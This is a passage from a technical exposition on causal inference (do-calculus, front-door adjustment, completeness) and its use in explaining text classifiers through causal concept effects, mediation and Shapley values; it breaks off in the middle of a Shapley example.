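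The same derivation works for other graphs and sets of variables if the set meets Pearl's back-door criterion. No variable in the set may be a descendant of the treatment, and the set must block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. The text does not meet the first condition because it is a descendant of the adjectives.

Researchers don't always need to measure every common cause of treatment and outcome, but adjusting only for an obvious one is sometimes not enough. In one of Pearl's graphs, a variable affects both treatment and outcome, so the researcher has to adjust for it. That variable is also a collider on another back-door path, and adjusting for it opens that path. The researcher therefore also has to adjust for one of two other variables on the path, and can pick whichever is cheaper to measure.

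### The front-door formula

Back-door adjustment is impossible if the only common cause of treatment and outcome is hidden. The effect may still be identifiable if the researcher can measure a variable on the causal path between them. Pearl's example is smoking (S), tar in the lungs (T) and lung cancer (Y), with a hidden genotype (U) that causes both nicotine craving and cancer. The arrows are S → T, T → Y, U → S and U → Y. The graph assumes that smoking causes cancer only through tar, and that the genotype affects tar only through smoking.

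The derivation again starts by splitting the effect, this time by the amount of tar:

P(y | do(s)) = ∑ₜ P(y | do(s), t) × P(t | do(s))

It then continues in four steps.

1. Rule 2 gives P(t | do(s)) = P(t | s). With the arrow out of S cut, the only path from S to T is S ← U → Y ← T, which the collider Y blocks.
2. Rule 2 also gives P(y | do(s), t) = P(y | do(s), do(t)). This step introduces an action instead of removing one. With the arrows into S and out of T cut, no path connects T to Y.
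3. Rule 3 gives P(y | do(s), do(t)) = P(y | do(t)). Once someone has fixed the amount of tar, smoking has no other way to affect cancer.
4. What remains is the effect of tar on cancer. The only back-door path is T ← S ← U → Y, and smoking blocks it. The back-door formula therefore gives P(y | do(t)) = ∑ₛ′ P(y | t, s′) × P(s′).

Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(s)) = ∑ₜ P(t | s) × ∑ₛ′ P(y | t, s′) × P(s′)

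Here s is the smoking behaviour that the intervention imposes, while s′ runs over everything people actually do. The genotype does not appear anywhere.

We can apply the formula to an invented population in which half the people smoke. Tar is present in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and the cancer rates are as follows.

| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Non-smokers | 0.38 | 0.18 |

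Overall, the cancer rate is 0.60 among smokers and 0.20 among non-smokers, a difference of 0.40. Averaging each column over smokers and non-smokers gives a cancer rate of 0.50 if everyone had tar and 0.30 if nobody did. If everyone smoked, the rate would be 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.48, and if nobody smoked, it would be 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.32. So smoking raises the cancer rate by 0.16, and the other 0.24 of the difference comes from the genotype.

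Pearl points out that the formula goes against a common warning in statistics never to adjust for a variable that the treatment affects. Smoking affects tar, but the formula avoids the usual error because it estimates the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer separately before combining them.

### An effect that is not identifiable

Without the variable in between, the rules cannot remove do(c) from P(x | do(c)). Suppose C is the tone of an article's adjectives and X is reduced to a single feature of the text, whether its closing verdict on the politician is favourable. The author's private opinion, U, is unobserved. The arrows are C → X, U → C and U → X. Rule 2 cannot turn do(c) into an observation because the path C ← U → X is open and we cannot condition on U. Rule 3 cannot drop do(c) because there is an arrow from C to X.

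Two models with this graph show that the rules are not at fault. In both, U is either liking or disliking the politician, with equal probability.

- In model 1, authors ignore their opinion and choose the tone of the adjectives by another coin toss. The verdict then matches the adjectives in 80% of articles.
- In model 2, authors use positive adjectives exactly when they like the politician. The verdict matches their opinion in 80% of articles, whatever the adjectives.

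Each model leads to the same 1,000 articles:

| | Favourable verdict | Unfavourable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Positive adjectives | 400 | 100 |
| Other adjectives | 100 | 400 |

Now an editor puts positive adjectives in every article. In model 1, 80% of the verdicts are favourable, compared with 20% if the editor bans them. In model 2, half the verdicts are favourable either way. The effect is 0.6 in model 1 and zero in model 2, and collecting more articles cannot show which model is correct. Both models fit the graph, because an arrow allows an effect of any size, including none.

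Pearl calls this arrangement a bow pattern. It can still prevent identification in a larger graph, even with a variable that affects the treatment and is unrelated to the hidden cause. Clinical trials in which some patients disobey their assignment have this form. Researchers offer the drug at random, but patients' own reasons affect whether they take it. If all the equations are linear, the effect is identifiable. Suppose the offer raises the share of patients who take the drug by 0.5 and the recovery rate by 0.1. The effect of the drug is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the equations may be nonlinear, the data generally give only upper and lower bounds on the effect.

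A researcher who cannot defend such an assumption needs more measurements or an experiment. In *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification*, Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash (2022) study how to find the cheapest set of interventions that makes an effect identifiable. They prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

### Completeness

A derivation might fail because the effect is unidentifiable, as in the bow pattern, because the rules are too weak, or because the researcher missed the right sequence of steps. In 1995 Pearl left open whether the three rules suffice for every identifiable effect. Two 2006 papers independently proved that they do, one by Huang and Valtorta and the other Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*. If an effect is identifiable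 from the joint distribution of the observed variables, some sequence of the rules and ordinary probability steps removes all its do-terms.

Huang and Valtorta's proof uses an algorithm based on work by Jin Tian and Pearl. The algorithm groups observed variables that hidden common causes link, directly or through a chain. For each group it computes a factor, which is the distribution the group would have if an intervention fixed all the other observed variables. Within a factor, it can sum out any variable that is not an ancestor of the variables of interest. It repeats these operations on smaller and smaller groups until it has isolated the effect or can go no further.

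In the smoking example, smoking and cancer form one group because the genotype affects both, and tar forms another. The factor for tar is P(t | s). The factor for smoking and cancer is P(s) × P(y | t, s). This second factor describes a world in which someone has fixed the tar, so smoking is no longer an ancestor of cancer and the algorithm sums it out. Multiplying the result by P(t | s) and summing over tar gives the front-door formula. In the bow pattern, the adjectives and the verdict form a single group, and the adjectives are a parent of the verdict. The algorithm can't split the group or sum out the adjectives, so it reports failure.

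Huang and Valtorta had already shown that the algorithm fails only when the effect is unidentifiable. The remaining step was to show that rules 2 and 3, together with ordinary probability, can reproduce both of the algorithm's operations. The rules can therefore identify every effect that the algorithm can.

*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2006) extended the result to effects within a subgroup, such as the effect of adjectives among articles with a certain kind of headline. All these proofs allow the functions in the model to take any form, so they don't conflict with the drug trial, where linearity makes an otherwise unidentifiable effect identifiable.

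### Data from several sources

The rules can also combine experiments with observations. In an example from Pearl's 2012 lecture, researchers have run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the cities differ only in their age distributions, the effect in New York is the average of the effects for each age group in Los Angeles, weighted by that group's share of New York's population. Pearl's 1995 paper covers experiments on a substitute variable, such as diet in place of cholesterol. A trial that assigns diets identifies the effect of cholesterol on heart disease if diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and no hidden cause affects both cholesterol and the heart.

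Finding a derivation by hand becomes tedious with many datasets. Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen (2019), in *Causal Effect Identification from Multiple Incomplete Data Sources*, automated the task with do-search, a program that tries sequences of the rules on any collection of observational and experimental distributions. Any formula it finds is correct, but it was less clear whether a failed search meant that no formula existed. *Do-search* (2020), a description of the tool, acknowledges that nobody had shown the rules to be complete for data from multiple sources.

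Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) proved in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* that the three rules are not complete for every class of problems. Earlier proofs of completeness each depended on a particular algorithm, so where nobody had an algorithm, there was no way to prove even that the rules were incomplete. Kivva and colleagues define completeness without relying on an algorithm. Under their definition, the do-calculus is complete for a class of problems if, for every quantity that is identifiable in the two-model sense, some sequence of the three rules and standard probability steps turns it into an expression containing only the given distributions. They confirm that the do-calculus is complete in this sense for observational data and for collections of experiments in which the experimenter fixes every observed variable that the dataset does not record.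 It is not complete when datasets may omit variables without the experimenter fixing them.

Their counterexample has four observed variables and one hidden one. To make it concrete, suppose that the day's events (U) influence the tone of a newspaper (N) and of a radio bulletin (B). The newspaper affects the mood of its readers (R), and the bulletin affects the mood of its listeners (L). The arrows are U → N, U → B, N → R and B → L. Three studies have each recorded two variables:

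- the newspaper's tone and the bulletin's tone, P(n, b)
- the newspaper's tone and the listeners' mood, P(n, l)
- the bulletin's tone and the readers' mood, P(b, r)

The question is how the moods of readers and listeners go together, P(r, l). No study recorded both. Since N separates readers from listeners and from the bulletin, two equations hold:

P(r, l) = ∑ₙ P(r | n) × P(n, l)

P(b, r) = ∑ₙ P(r | n) × P(n, b)

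The only unknown on the right of either equation is P(r | n), how readers respond to their newspaper. The second equation holds for each tone b of the bulletin, so it is a system of linear equations for this unknown. It may have many solutions, and Kivva and colleagues show that P(r | n) is indeed not identifiable. But every solution gives the same P(r, l). To see why, call a solution q(n) and use the fact that P(n, l) is the sum of P(n, b) × P(l | b) over b:

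∑ₙ q(n) × P(n, l) = ∑_b P(l | b) × ∑ₙ q(n) × P(n, b) = ∑_b P(l | b) × P(b, r)

The last expression does not contain q, so it doesn't matter which solution the researcher picks. P(r, l) is identifiable, even though one of the quantities used to compute it is not.

The do-calculus cannot derive this answer. Each step only adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides, so when the variables have finitely many values, a derivation ends in one fraction of polynomials that must hold for every model with the graph. Kivva and colleagues test this on a family of models in which each variable is either −1 or 1 with equal probability. Let k be the correlation between the newspaper and the bulletin, p the correlation between the newspaper and its readers, and q the correlation between the bulletin and its listeners. The three studies then give the correlations k, kq and kp, and the researcher wants kpq, the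 correlation between the two moods. If k = 0.2 and p = q = 0.5, the studies give 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the answer is 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.05.

In general the answer is (kp × kq)/k. If the newspaper and the bulletin are unrelated, k is zero and the formula gives 0/0, although the right answer is zero. Kivva and colleagues prove that no other fraction of polynomials avoids this problem. Any fraction that agrees with the formula wherever k is not zero must have a denominator of zero when all three observed correlations are zero, and some models have those correlations.

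The do-calculus therefore fails here because of the form the answer takes. With two-valued variables, a researcher could use one formula when the newspaper and the bulletin are related and another, P(r) × P(l), when they are not, but the do-calculus has no step for making that choice. Solving the linear equations numerically also works. The example involves no intervention, since P(r, l) contains no do-term. The theorem of 2006 still holds for a single observational dataset that records all the observed variables together, so proving that the rules cannot remove the do-terms proves that the effect is unidentifiable. With several partial datasets, another method might still find the answer when the rules cannot.

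## The causal effect of a concept on a classifier's output

To explain a text classifier in causal terms, researchers treat a concept as the treatment and the classifier's output as the outcome. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, call the average treatment effect in this setting the causal concept effect, or CaCE. With an encoder φ and a classification layer f, changing a concept C from c to c′ has the effect

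CaCE(c → c′) = E[f(φ(X)) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(φ(X)) | do(C = c)]

A classifier returns one probability per class, so the CaCE consists of one number per class, and these numbers sum to zero. In the politician example, changing the adjectives to positive ones has a CaCE of 0.20 on the score for "positive".

Goyal and colleagues introduced CaCE for images. In their hypothetical example, cars and bicycles usually appear together in photographs, but the classifier recognises bicycles without relying on cars. An explanation method based on correlations could still list cars among the reasons for the answer "bicycle". Editing the cars out of the photographs would barely change the output, so the CaCE of cars is close to zero.

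Their main experiment uses drawings of a single bar. The classifier has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept is the bar's colour, red or green. Because the researchers draw the images themselves, they can recolour every bar and average the resulting changes in output to get the true CaCE. They compare it with two measures that involve no intervention. One is the difference in average output between images with and without the concept. The other is TCAV, which finds a direction for the concept in the network's representations and counts how often a small step in that direction would raise the score of a class.

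| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True CaCE | Difference in averages | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the top row, the averages differ by 0.21 even though the classifier ignores colour, because colour and orientation are correlated in the data. If both orientations are equally common, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so the averages would differ by 0.20 even for a perfect classifier with no access to colour.

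Goyal and colleagues also trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ only in colour, for cases where nobody can redraw the originals. Its estimates came within 0.05 of the true CaCE in all four settings in the table. A variant that altered existing images instead of generating both members of a pair was much less accurate, with an estimate of 0.30 where the true value was 0.58.

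### Effects on a single text

The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) is the corresponding quantity for one text. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, define it as

ICaCE(x_u, c → c′) = E[f(φ(X)) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(φ(x_u))

Here u is the state of affairs that led to the text, such as one diner's evening at a restaurant, and x_u is the review the diner wrote. The formula keeps u fixed and changes only the concept. It contains a mean because the same evening could lead to differently worded reviews. In practice, Abraham and colleagues replace the mean with a single rewritten review. If the original praises the lobster and complains about the waiter, the rewritten one criticises the lobster and keeps the complaint about the waiter. If the classifier's score for "positive" falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the ICaCE for that class is −0.4.

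Averaging individual effects gives the CaCE only if the texts are representative of the whole population. Suppose positive adjectives raise the score by 0.1 in articles about uncontroversial politicians and by 0.3 in articles about controversial ones. Half the articles are about each kind, so the CaCE is 0.20. But 80% of the articles without positive adjectives are about controversial politicians, so the average effect of adding positive adjectives to those articles is 0.26. Abraham and colleagues average over pairs in which the concept changes from c to c′, so their result can differ from the CaCE in the same way. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing a version with c and a version with c′ for every text in the sample, whatever the concept's original value.

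### Identification when the outcome is a classifier

The mean output under an intervention is a sum over all possible texts:

E[f(φ(X)) | do(c)] = ∑ₓ f(φ(x)) × P(x | do(c))

Researchers can compute f(φ(x)) for any text by running the classifier, even for texts that nobody would write. The only unknown is therefore P(x | do(c)), the distribution of texts that people would write if the concept were set to c. In a drug trial, by contrast, the main unknown is how patients respond to the treatment.

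The distribution P(x | do(c)) does not depend on the classifier. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that counterfactual texts do not depend on the explained model either, so researchers can use the same set to explain many classifiers. Likewise, if P(x | do(c)) is identifiable, so is the CaCE for every classifier. If it is not, the CaCE may still be identifiable for particular classifiers. For example, if a classifier uses only headlines, knowing how the concept affects headlines is enough.

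If researchers have measured every common cause of the concept and the text, they can use the back-door formula to estimate the concept's effect. Goyal and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for natural images, because nobody knows the full causal graph behind them. Conditioning on the image itself does not solve the problem, since the image is a descendant of the concept. Similarly, an author's unmeasured political leaning can affect both the tone of the adjectives and the rest of an article. This creates the bow pattern, for which no do-calculus derivation can remove the do-term.

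The front-door formula may look like a way out, because the text lies on every causal path from concept to prediction, just as tar lies between smoking and cancer. But the formula requires that no hidden cause affects both the treatment and the variable in between. The genotype in the smoking example affects tar only through smoking, whereas the author's leaning affects the text directly. If a researcher applies the formula anyway, the result is

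∑ₓ P(x | c) × ∑_c′ P(y | x, c′) × P(c′) = ∑ₓ P(x | c) × P(y | x) = P(y | c)

The inner sum reduces to P(y | x) because the prediction depends only on the text. The whole formula then equals the ordinary conditional probability P(y | c), which is 0.50 in the politician example instead of 0.20. If nothing confounds the concept and the text, P(y | c) is the right answer, but the front-door formula is unnecessary.

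Most researchers therefore try to produce the missing texts, or substitutes for them, instead of deriving a formula. They use the do-operator to define what they want to estimate but do not use the do-calculus, although some of their papers mention it.

### Positivity in text

A text contains traces of its author's leaning, education and subject, which can be confounders, but adjusting for the whole text fails because the text also determines the concept. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether polite complaints get faster answers. The back-door formula compares polite and rude complaints that have the same value of the adjustment variable. If that variable is the entire text, no such pairs exist, because the probability that a given complaint x is polite is either 0 or 1.

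Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, argue that the violation is only apparent, because the adjustment does not need the whole text. They divide a text into three parts:

- wording that depends only on the treatment, such as "please" and "thank you"
- wording that depends only on other properties, such as the name of the product
- wording that depends on both, such as a tactful description of a particular defect

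Wording that depends only on politeness is what makes politeness so easy to predict, but it is not a source of confounding. If researchers adjust only for the other two parts of the text, positivity can hold again. The effect they measure is then narrower, because it comes only from the wording they didn't adjust for. Gui and Veitch average this effect over the polite texts.

Nobody knows in advance which words belong to which part, so Gui and Veitch summarise each text x in two numbers: the expected outcome if it counts as polite, Q(1, x), and the expected outcome if it counts as rude, Q(0, x). A language model learns to predict both, using one output for polite texts and another for rude ones. Complaints with the same pair of numbers can be compared even if they have no words in common.

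The next step is to estimate how likely a complaint with a given pair of numbers is to be polite. This probability is easy to estimate because it depends on only two numbers. The final estimate combines it with the predicted outcomes, so errors in one partly make up for errors in the other. As a result, the method can work with a language model that learns slowly. The model's prediction error only has to shrink faster than n^(-1/4), where n is the sample size, while a simpler estimator that uses only the predictions needs it to shrink faster than n^(-1/2).

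Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect of a positive review. They varied the size of the effect, the amount of noise and the strength of the confounding. The new method had a smaller bias than the simpler estimator in seven of eight settings. Its bias was at most 0.114, while the simpler estimator's reached 0.563. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of runs, but the simpler estimator's intervals contained it in at most 2%.

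They also analysed real complaints to a US consumer finance agency. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to receive a response within 15 days. After adjustment, politeness raised the probability of a timely response by 20 percentage points.

In these studies the outcome is a reader's response. The method is harder to justify for a classifier's score because it assumes that once a reader has recognized a complaint as polite, the exact polite words make no further difference. That may be roughly true of a clerk, but a classifier can respond differently to "please" and "kindly".

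*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) examines how to estimate the effect of one feature of a text, such as a factual error, in isolation from the rest of its language. Researchers have to approximate the rest of the language, and a poor approximation omits relevant variables and biases the estimate. Lin and colleagues provide measures of how sensitive an estimate is to this bias, based on the fidelity of the approximation and on overlap. A more detailed approximation omits less, but it also reduces overlap by making the feature easier to predict from the rest of the text.

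When a combination of concepts is missing from the data, a researcher can also write a text that contains it and run the classifier on that text. For example, if no journalist has ever written warmly about a certain politician, there are no such articles to base an observational estimate on, but a researcher can write one and have the classifier score it. However, the article may not resemble what a journalist would have written.

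### Total and direct effects

When one concept affects another, "the effect of a concept" can refer to several quantities. Suppose a classifier scores CVs. An applicant's gender affects the text directly, through the name, pronouns and memberships, and may also affect it indirectly, through the applicant's choice of degree. The causal graph has the arrows gender → degree, gender → text, degree → text and text → score. A researcher who changes the applicant's gender must therefore decide whether the counterfactual applicant keeps the same degree.

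Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, defines the quantities that correspond to the possible answers. Let Y_g be the score an applicant would get under do(G = g), Y_{g,d} the score if someone also sets the degree to d, and D_g the degree the applicant would have under do(G = g). For a change from g to g′:

- Total effect: TE = E[Y_{g′}] − E[Y_g]
- Controlled direct effect: CDE(d) = E[Y_{g′,d}] − E[Y_{g,d}]
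- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y_{g′,D_g}] − E[Y_g]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y_{g,D_{g′}}] − E[Y_g]

The controlled direct effect is the effect of changing gender when everyone has the same degree. The natural direct effect is the effect of changing gender when each applicant keeps the degree they would have had anyway. The natural indirect effect is the effect of changing only the degree, to what it would have been if the gender had changed. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", and Pearl later adopted it under a new name.

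We can calculate these effects for an invented classifier. Suppose 60% of men and 30% of women have an engineering degree, nothing confounds the variables, and the average scores are as follows.

| | Engineering degree | No engineering degree |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Women | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Men score 0.64 on average and women 0.39. Changing "man" to "woman" has these effects:

| Effect | What happens to the degree | Change in score |
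|---|---|---|
| Total | Becomes as common as among women | −0.25 |
| Controlled direct | Everyone has one | −0.20 |
| Controlled direct | Nobody has one | −0.10 |
| Natural direct | Stays as common as among men | −0.16 |
| Natural indirect (gender stays "man") | Becomes as common as among women | −0.12 |

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to −0.28, not the total effect of −0.25, because this classifier lowers women's scores more if they have a degree. Pearl shows that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. Giving women the degrees they would have had as men raises their average score by 0.09, and −0.16 − 0.09 = −0.25. In linear models, the natural direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect.

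Researchers use the name CaCE for more than one of these quantities. Toker and colleagues let a change in one concept carry through to the concepts it affects before a language model generates the new text, so they measure a total effect, which is −0.25 in this example. In the model by Goyal and colleagues, a single function produces all the concepts, and the intervention overwrites one of them and leaves the others unchanged. If half the applicants are women, 45% of all applicants have an engineering degree, and the effect is 0.45 × (−0.20) + 0.55 × (−0.10) = −0.145, which is a direct effect averaged over men and women. Both groups write the same formula with do(C = c), and the difference comes entirely from their causal models.

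The appropriate effect depends on the purpose. Pearl quotes a 1996 US court ruling that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or religion and everything else had been the same. Pearl formalises this as the natural direct effect, which holds the applicant's degree fixed. A company that plans to remove every direct sign of gender from CVs would want to know the natural indirect effect, because that part of the difference would remain. The total effect is relevant to someone who wants to know how much an applicant's gender affects the score by any route, including the choice of degree.

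In medicine, the total effect is usually the easiest to measure, because a randomised trial estimates it directly. The natural direct effect is harder, because nobody can give patients a treatment and also have them behave as they would have without it. For a classifier, the natural direct effect is easier to measure than the total effect. A researcher can change the name and pronouns on the CV, leave the applicant's actual degree unchanged and compare the scores. To find the total effect, the researcher must also know which degree the applicant would have chosen as a member of another gender, which the CV doesn't show.

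Some narrower questions cannot be answered from data even when every variable is measured and there are no hidden confounders. Suppose a CV shows only an applicant's degree and work experience, gender affects both, and the degree also affects the experience. Pearl shows that the part of gender's effect that runs through the degree and then the experience is not identifiable in a graph of this shape.

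In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) explicitly include the relations between concepts in the explanation. Their framework has three components: a structural causal model of the concepts, a function that turns the concepts and all remaining factors into an input (an image, text or graph), and the model being explained. They report the probability of sufficiency rather than a difference in average scores. This is the probability that a different concept value would have changed the classifier's decision, given the actual concept values and decision.

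Bjøru and colleagues demonstrate the framework on photographs of celebrities and a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. Among young women without makeup whom the classifier had labelled not attractive, adding makeup would change the label with probability 0.410. This figure includes makeup's effect on how the eyebrows and nose look. If only the makeup changes, the probability is 0.353. The exact structural equations are uncertain, so they also calculated the range of values that any equations compatible with their graph and data could give. The range is 0.401 to 0.442, so ignoring makeup's effects on other concepts underestimates its influence under any of these equations.

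However, the result depends on the graph. Bjøru and colleagues used a learning procedure in which a large language model decided the direction of the arrows. They also assume that the concepts are independent of the remaining factors in the input. They acknowledge that their demonstration violates this assumption, because the image generator receives the whole original photograph in place of the remaining factors. In text, an author's leaning would also violate the assumption if it were not one of the explanation's concepts, because it affects the choice of adjectives.

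### Do concepts cause texts?

All these definitions assume an arrow from the concept to the input. Goyal and colleagues defend this assumption with an example from earlier work on handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 produces a movement of the hand, which produces the image. In the same way, a journalist may decide to be harsh about a politician and then choose the words.

Many concepts describe the finished text. If "positive adjectives" means that an article contains more positive adjectives than negative ones, then the concept is a function of the text, and the causal arrow runs from the text to the concept. An intervention on the concept would replace this function with a constant and leave the text unchanged. Every such concept would therefore have zero effect on every classifier, even one that only counts adjectives.

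A researcher can avoid this by choosing a variable that comes before the text, such as the diner's opinion of the food or the writer's intention to be polite. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) take this approach and interpret the intervention as telling writers whether to use a certain property, which an experimenter could do. Because datasets rarely record what writers intended, Pryzant and colleagues distinguish the writer's intention from the reader's perception and from a proxy label that a word list or another classifier assigns to the text.

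They prove that the effect of the intention equals the effect of the perception under three conditions. Readers must perceive what the writer intended, the text must block all back-door paths between the perception and the outcome, and the other properties that readers perceive must not fully determine the one under study. If the proxy label contains errors, the estimated effect shrinks. With constant error rates, it becomes

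effect × (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)

where ε₀ is the share of texts labelled polite that readers do not perceive as polite, and ε₁ is the share of texts labelled impolite that they do perceive as polite. If both are 10%, a true effect of 0.20 appears as 0.16. The sign stays correct as long as the labels are better than chance and politeness works in the same direction in all texts. This guarantee also requires adjusting for the confounding parts of the text, without which the bias can be of any size.

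The condition that readers perceive what writers intended often fails. *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood* (2020) compared intentions and perceptions in online discussions and found that models trained on readers' perceptions of a comment's goal were worse at predicting the writer's actual goal than models trained on the writers' answers. Pryzant and colleagues consider the condition plausible for product reviews, where the star rating shows the writer's opinion.

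A clerk's perception of a text's politeness affects how quickly the clerk replies, so it lies on the causal path from the text to the outcome. When a classifier produces the outcome, no human perception lies on that path, so changing what a person thinks of the text would not change the score. The writer's intention can still be a cause of the score. But researchers usually get concept labels from people who read the texts, and these readers may mislabel a sarcastic "what a delightful idea".

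### Gender, race and modularity

Social categories raise a deeper problem. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a given society, rather than social facts caused by a trait that first exists on its own. They call such relations constitutive. Two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, for example, constitute a water molecule rather than cause it.

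Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate this with religion. Suppose a causal graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". Under modularity, a researcher can replace Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue for all Catholics and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They object that a religion without Mass would no longer be Catholicism as we know it, so there is no reason to expect it to have the same effects. Their claim is about Catholicism as a category, and they accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass.

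Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to competitive ones. Pearl draws an arrow from sex to department and arrows from both to admission, and counts only the direct effect of sex as discrimination. They reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex, so the graph divides one thing into a cause and its effect. The same criticism applies to the arrow from gender to degree in the CV example. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also extend the argument to race. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) reaches a compatible view through a different argument, describing racial classification as part of state institutions that civil society reinforces.

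Pearl answered earlier critics of modularity by arguing that a model can represent an intervention even if nobody can carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that their objection does not depend on whether anyone can. If a water molecule loses a hydrogen atom, what remains is no longer water and has different properties. Their objection resembles Holland's worry about whether a unit stays the same after its attributes change, but applies it to the whole category.

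Bjøru and colleagues offer a partial defence of such arrows. Their model contains an arrow from gender to smiling, although they do not believe that gender makes people smile. The arrow can stand for a longer process, in which people's experience of gendered expectations shapes their habits, so including it does not require claiming that sex affects behaviour on its own. The objection about constitution still applies, because the model depends on the assumption that gender would remain the same thing if those expectations were different.

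Researchers who study classifiers can give a stronger reply by limiting their claim to the effect of particular words. They can replace the name and pronouns in a CV and score the new text without settling what gender is. The difference between the original and new scores is the effect of those words in that CV. A large difference is good evidence that the classifier treats applicants differently because of signs of their gender. No difference is weaker evidence of equal treatment, since the classifier may still penalise career breaks or membership of a women's chess club.

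The objection is strongest against the total effect, which requires a view of how an applicant's whole life would have gone with a different gender. It also applies to direct effects, though less strongly. Suppose the applicant has a degree from a women's college. If the researcher changes the name and pronouns but keeps the degree, the new CV describes a man with a history that hardly any man could have. Changing the college too would mean that the comparison no longer holds education fixed.

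## Interventions on words

Deleting or replacing words in a text requires no hypothesis about how people write, so it avoids the main obstacle to measuring the effect of a concept. But the researcher still has to decide what to put in a word's place and how to summarise the results when many words jointly affect the score.

### Perturbed inputs

In *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) study programs that turn one sequence into another, such as translation systems. A classifier is the special case with a single output.

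1. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and reconstructs it, adds noise to the vector to produce variants of the input. For example, "Students said they looked forward to his class" becomes "Students said they looked around to his class".
2. The translation system processes every variant. For each word of the original translation, a logistic regression predicts whether the word still appears, given which of the original input words survived.
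3. The regression coefficients become the weights of a graph between input and output words. An algorithm divides this graph into groups of strongly linked words, taking the uncertainty of the coefficients into account.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the method on a bias they had planted in a translation system's training data. They took about 6,000 informal French sentences, put "However" in front of the English versions, and added a million sentence pairs without that word. A system trained on this data translated "However, you might think this is good" with the informal "tu". The method linked "tu" to "However", and when they deleted "However", the system switched to the formal register. They also examined Microsoft's Azure translator, where the method linked "charming" to the feminine "danseuse" and "doctor" to the masculine "ce".

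The paper calls these links causal, although it doesn't cite Pearl. Each variant is an intervention on the whole input, but attributing a change to one word takes further assumptions, because the autoencoder often alters several words at once. The regression includes all the original words, which separates their influences if their effects are roughly additive. However, it leaves out the words that the autoencoder inserted. If the autoencoder usually replaces "students" with "producers", the regression cannot separate the effect of losing "students" from the effect of gaining "producers".

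### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the payoff of a joint effort among the players. In a text, the words are the players and the classifier's score is the payoff. Let v(S) be the average score when a researcher keeps the words in S and treats all other words as missing. The Shapley value of word i in a text of n words is

φᵢ = ∑_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

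where S runs over all sets of words that do not include i. This is the average change in score from adding word i, taken over every order in which one could add the words.

Suppose a review consists of the words "not good". The score for "positive" is 0.5 with neither word, 0.4 with only "not", 0.9 with only "good", and 0.1 with both.

- Adding "not" changes the score by −0.1 if it comes first and by −0.8 if "good" is already there. Its Shapley value is −0.45.
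- Adding "good" changes the score by 0.4 if it comes first and by −0.3 if "not" is already there. Its Shapley value is 0.05.

The two values add up to −0.40, the difference between the review's score and the starting point of 0.5. The value for "good" is slightly positive, even though deleting "good" from this review would raise its score from 0.1 to 0.4. This can happen because a Shapley value averages a word's effect over different contexts, most of which are not the text being explained.

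The formula requires v(S) for every subset S of the words, which is more than a million values for a 20-word text. Software therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets. It must also replace the words missing from each subset, usually by averaging over words from other texts. The replacements can come from the conditional distribution, which uses only texts that share the words in S, or from the marginal distribution, which uses all texts.

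The choice matters when words are correlated. Imagine a classifier that gives a "negative" score of 1 if an article contains "vindictive" and 0 otherwise. Half the articles contain "vindictive", half contain a certain politician's name, and 80% contain both or neither. For an article with both, the average scores are as follows.

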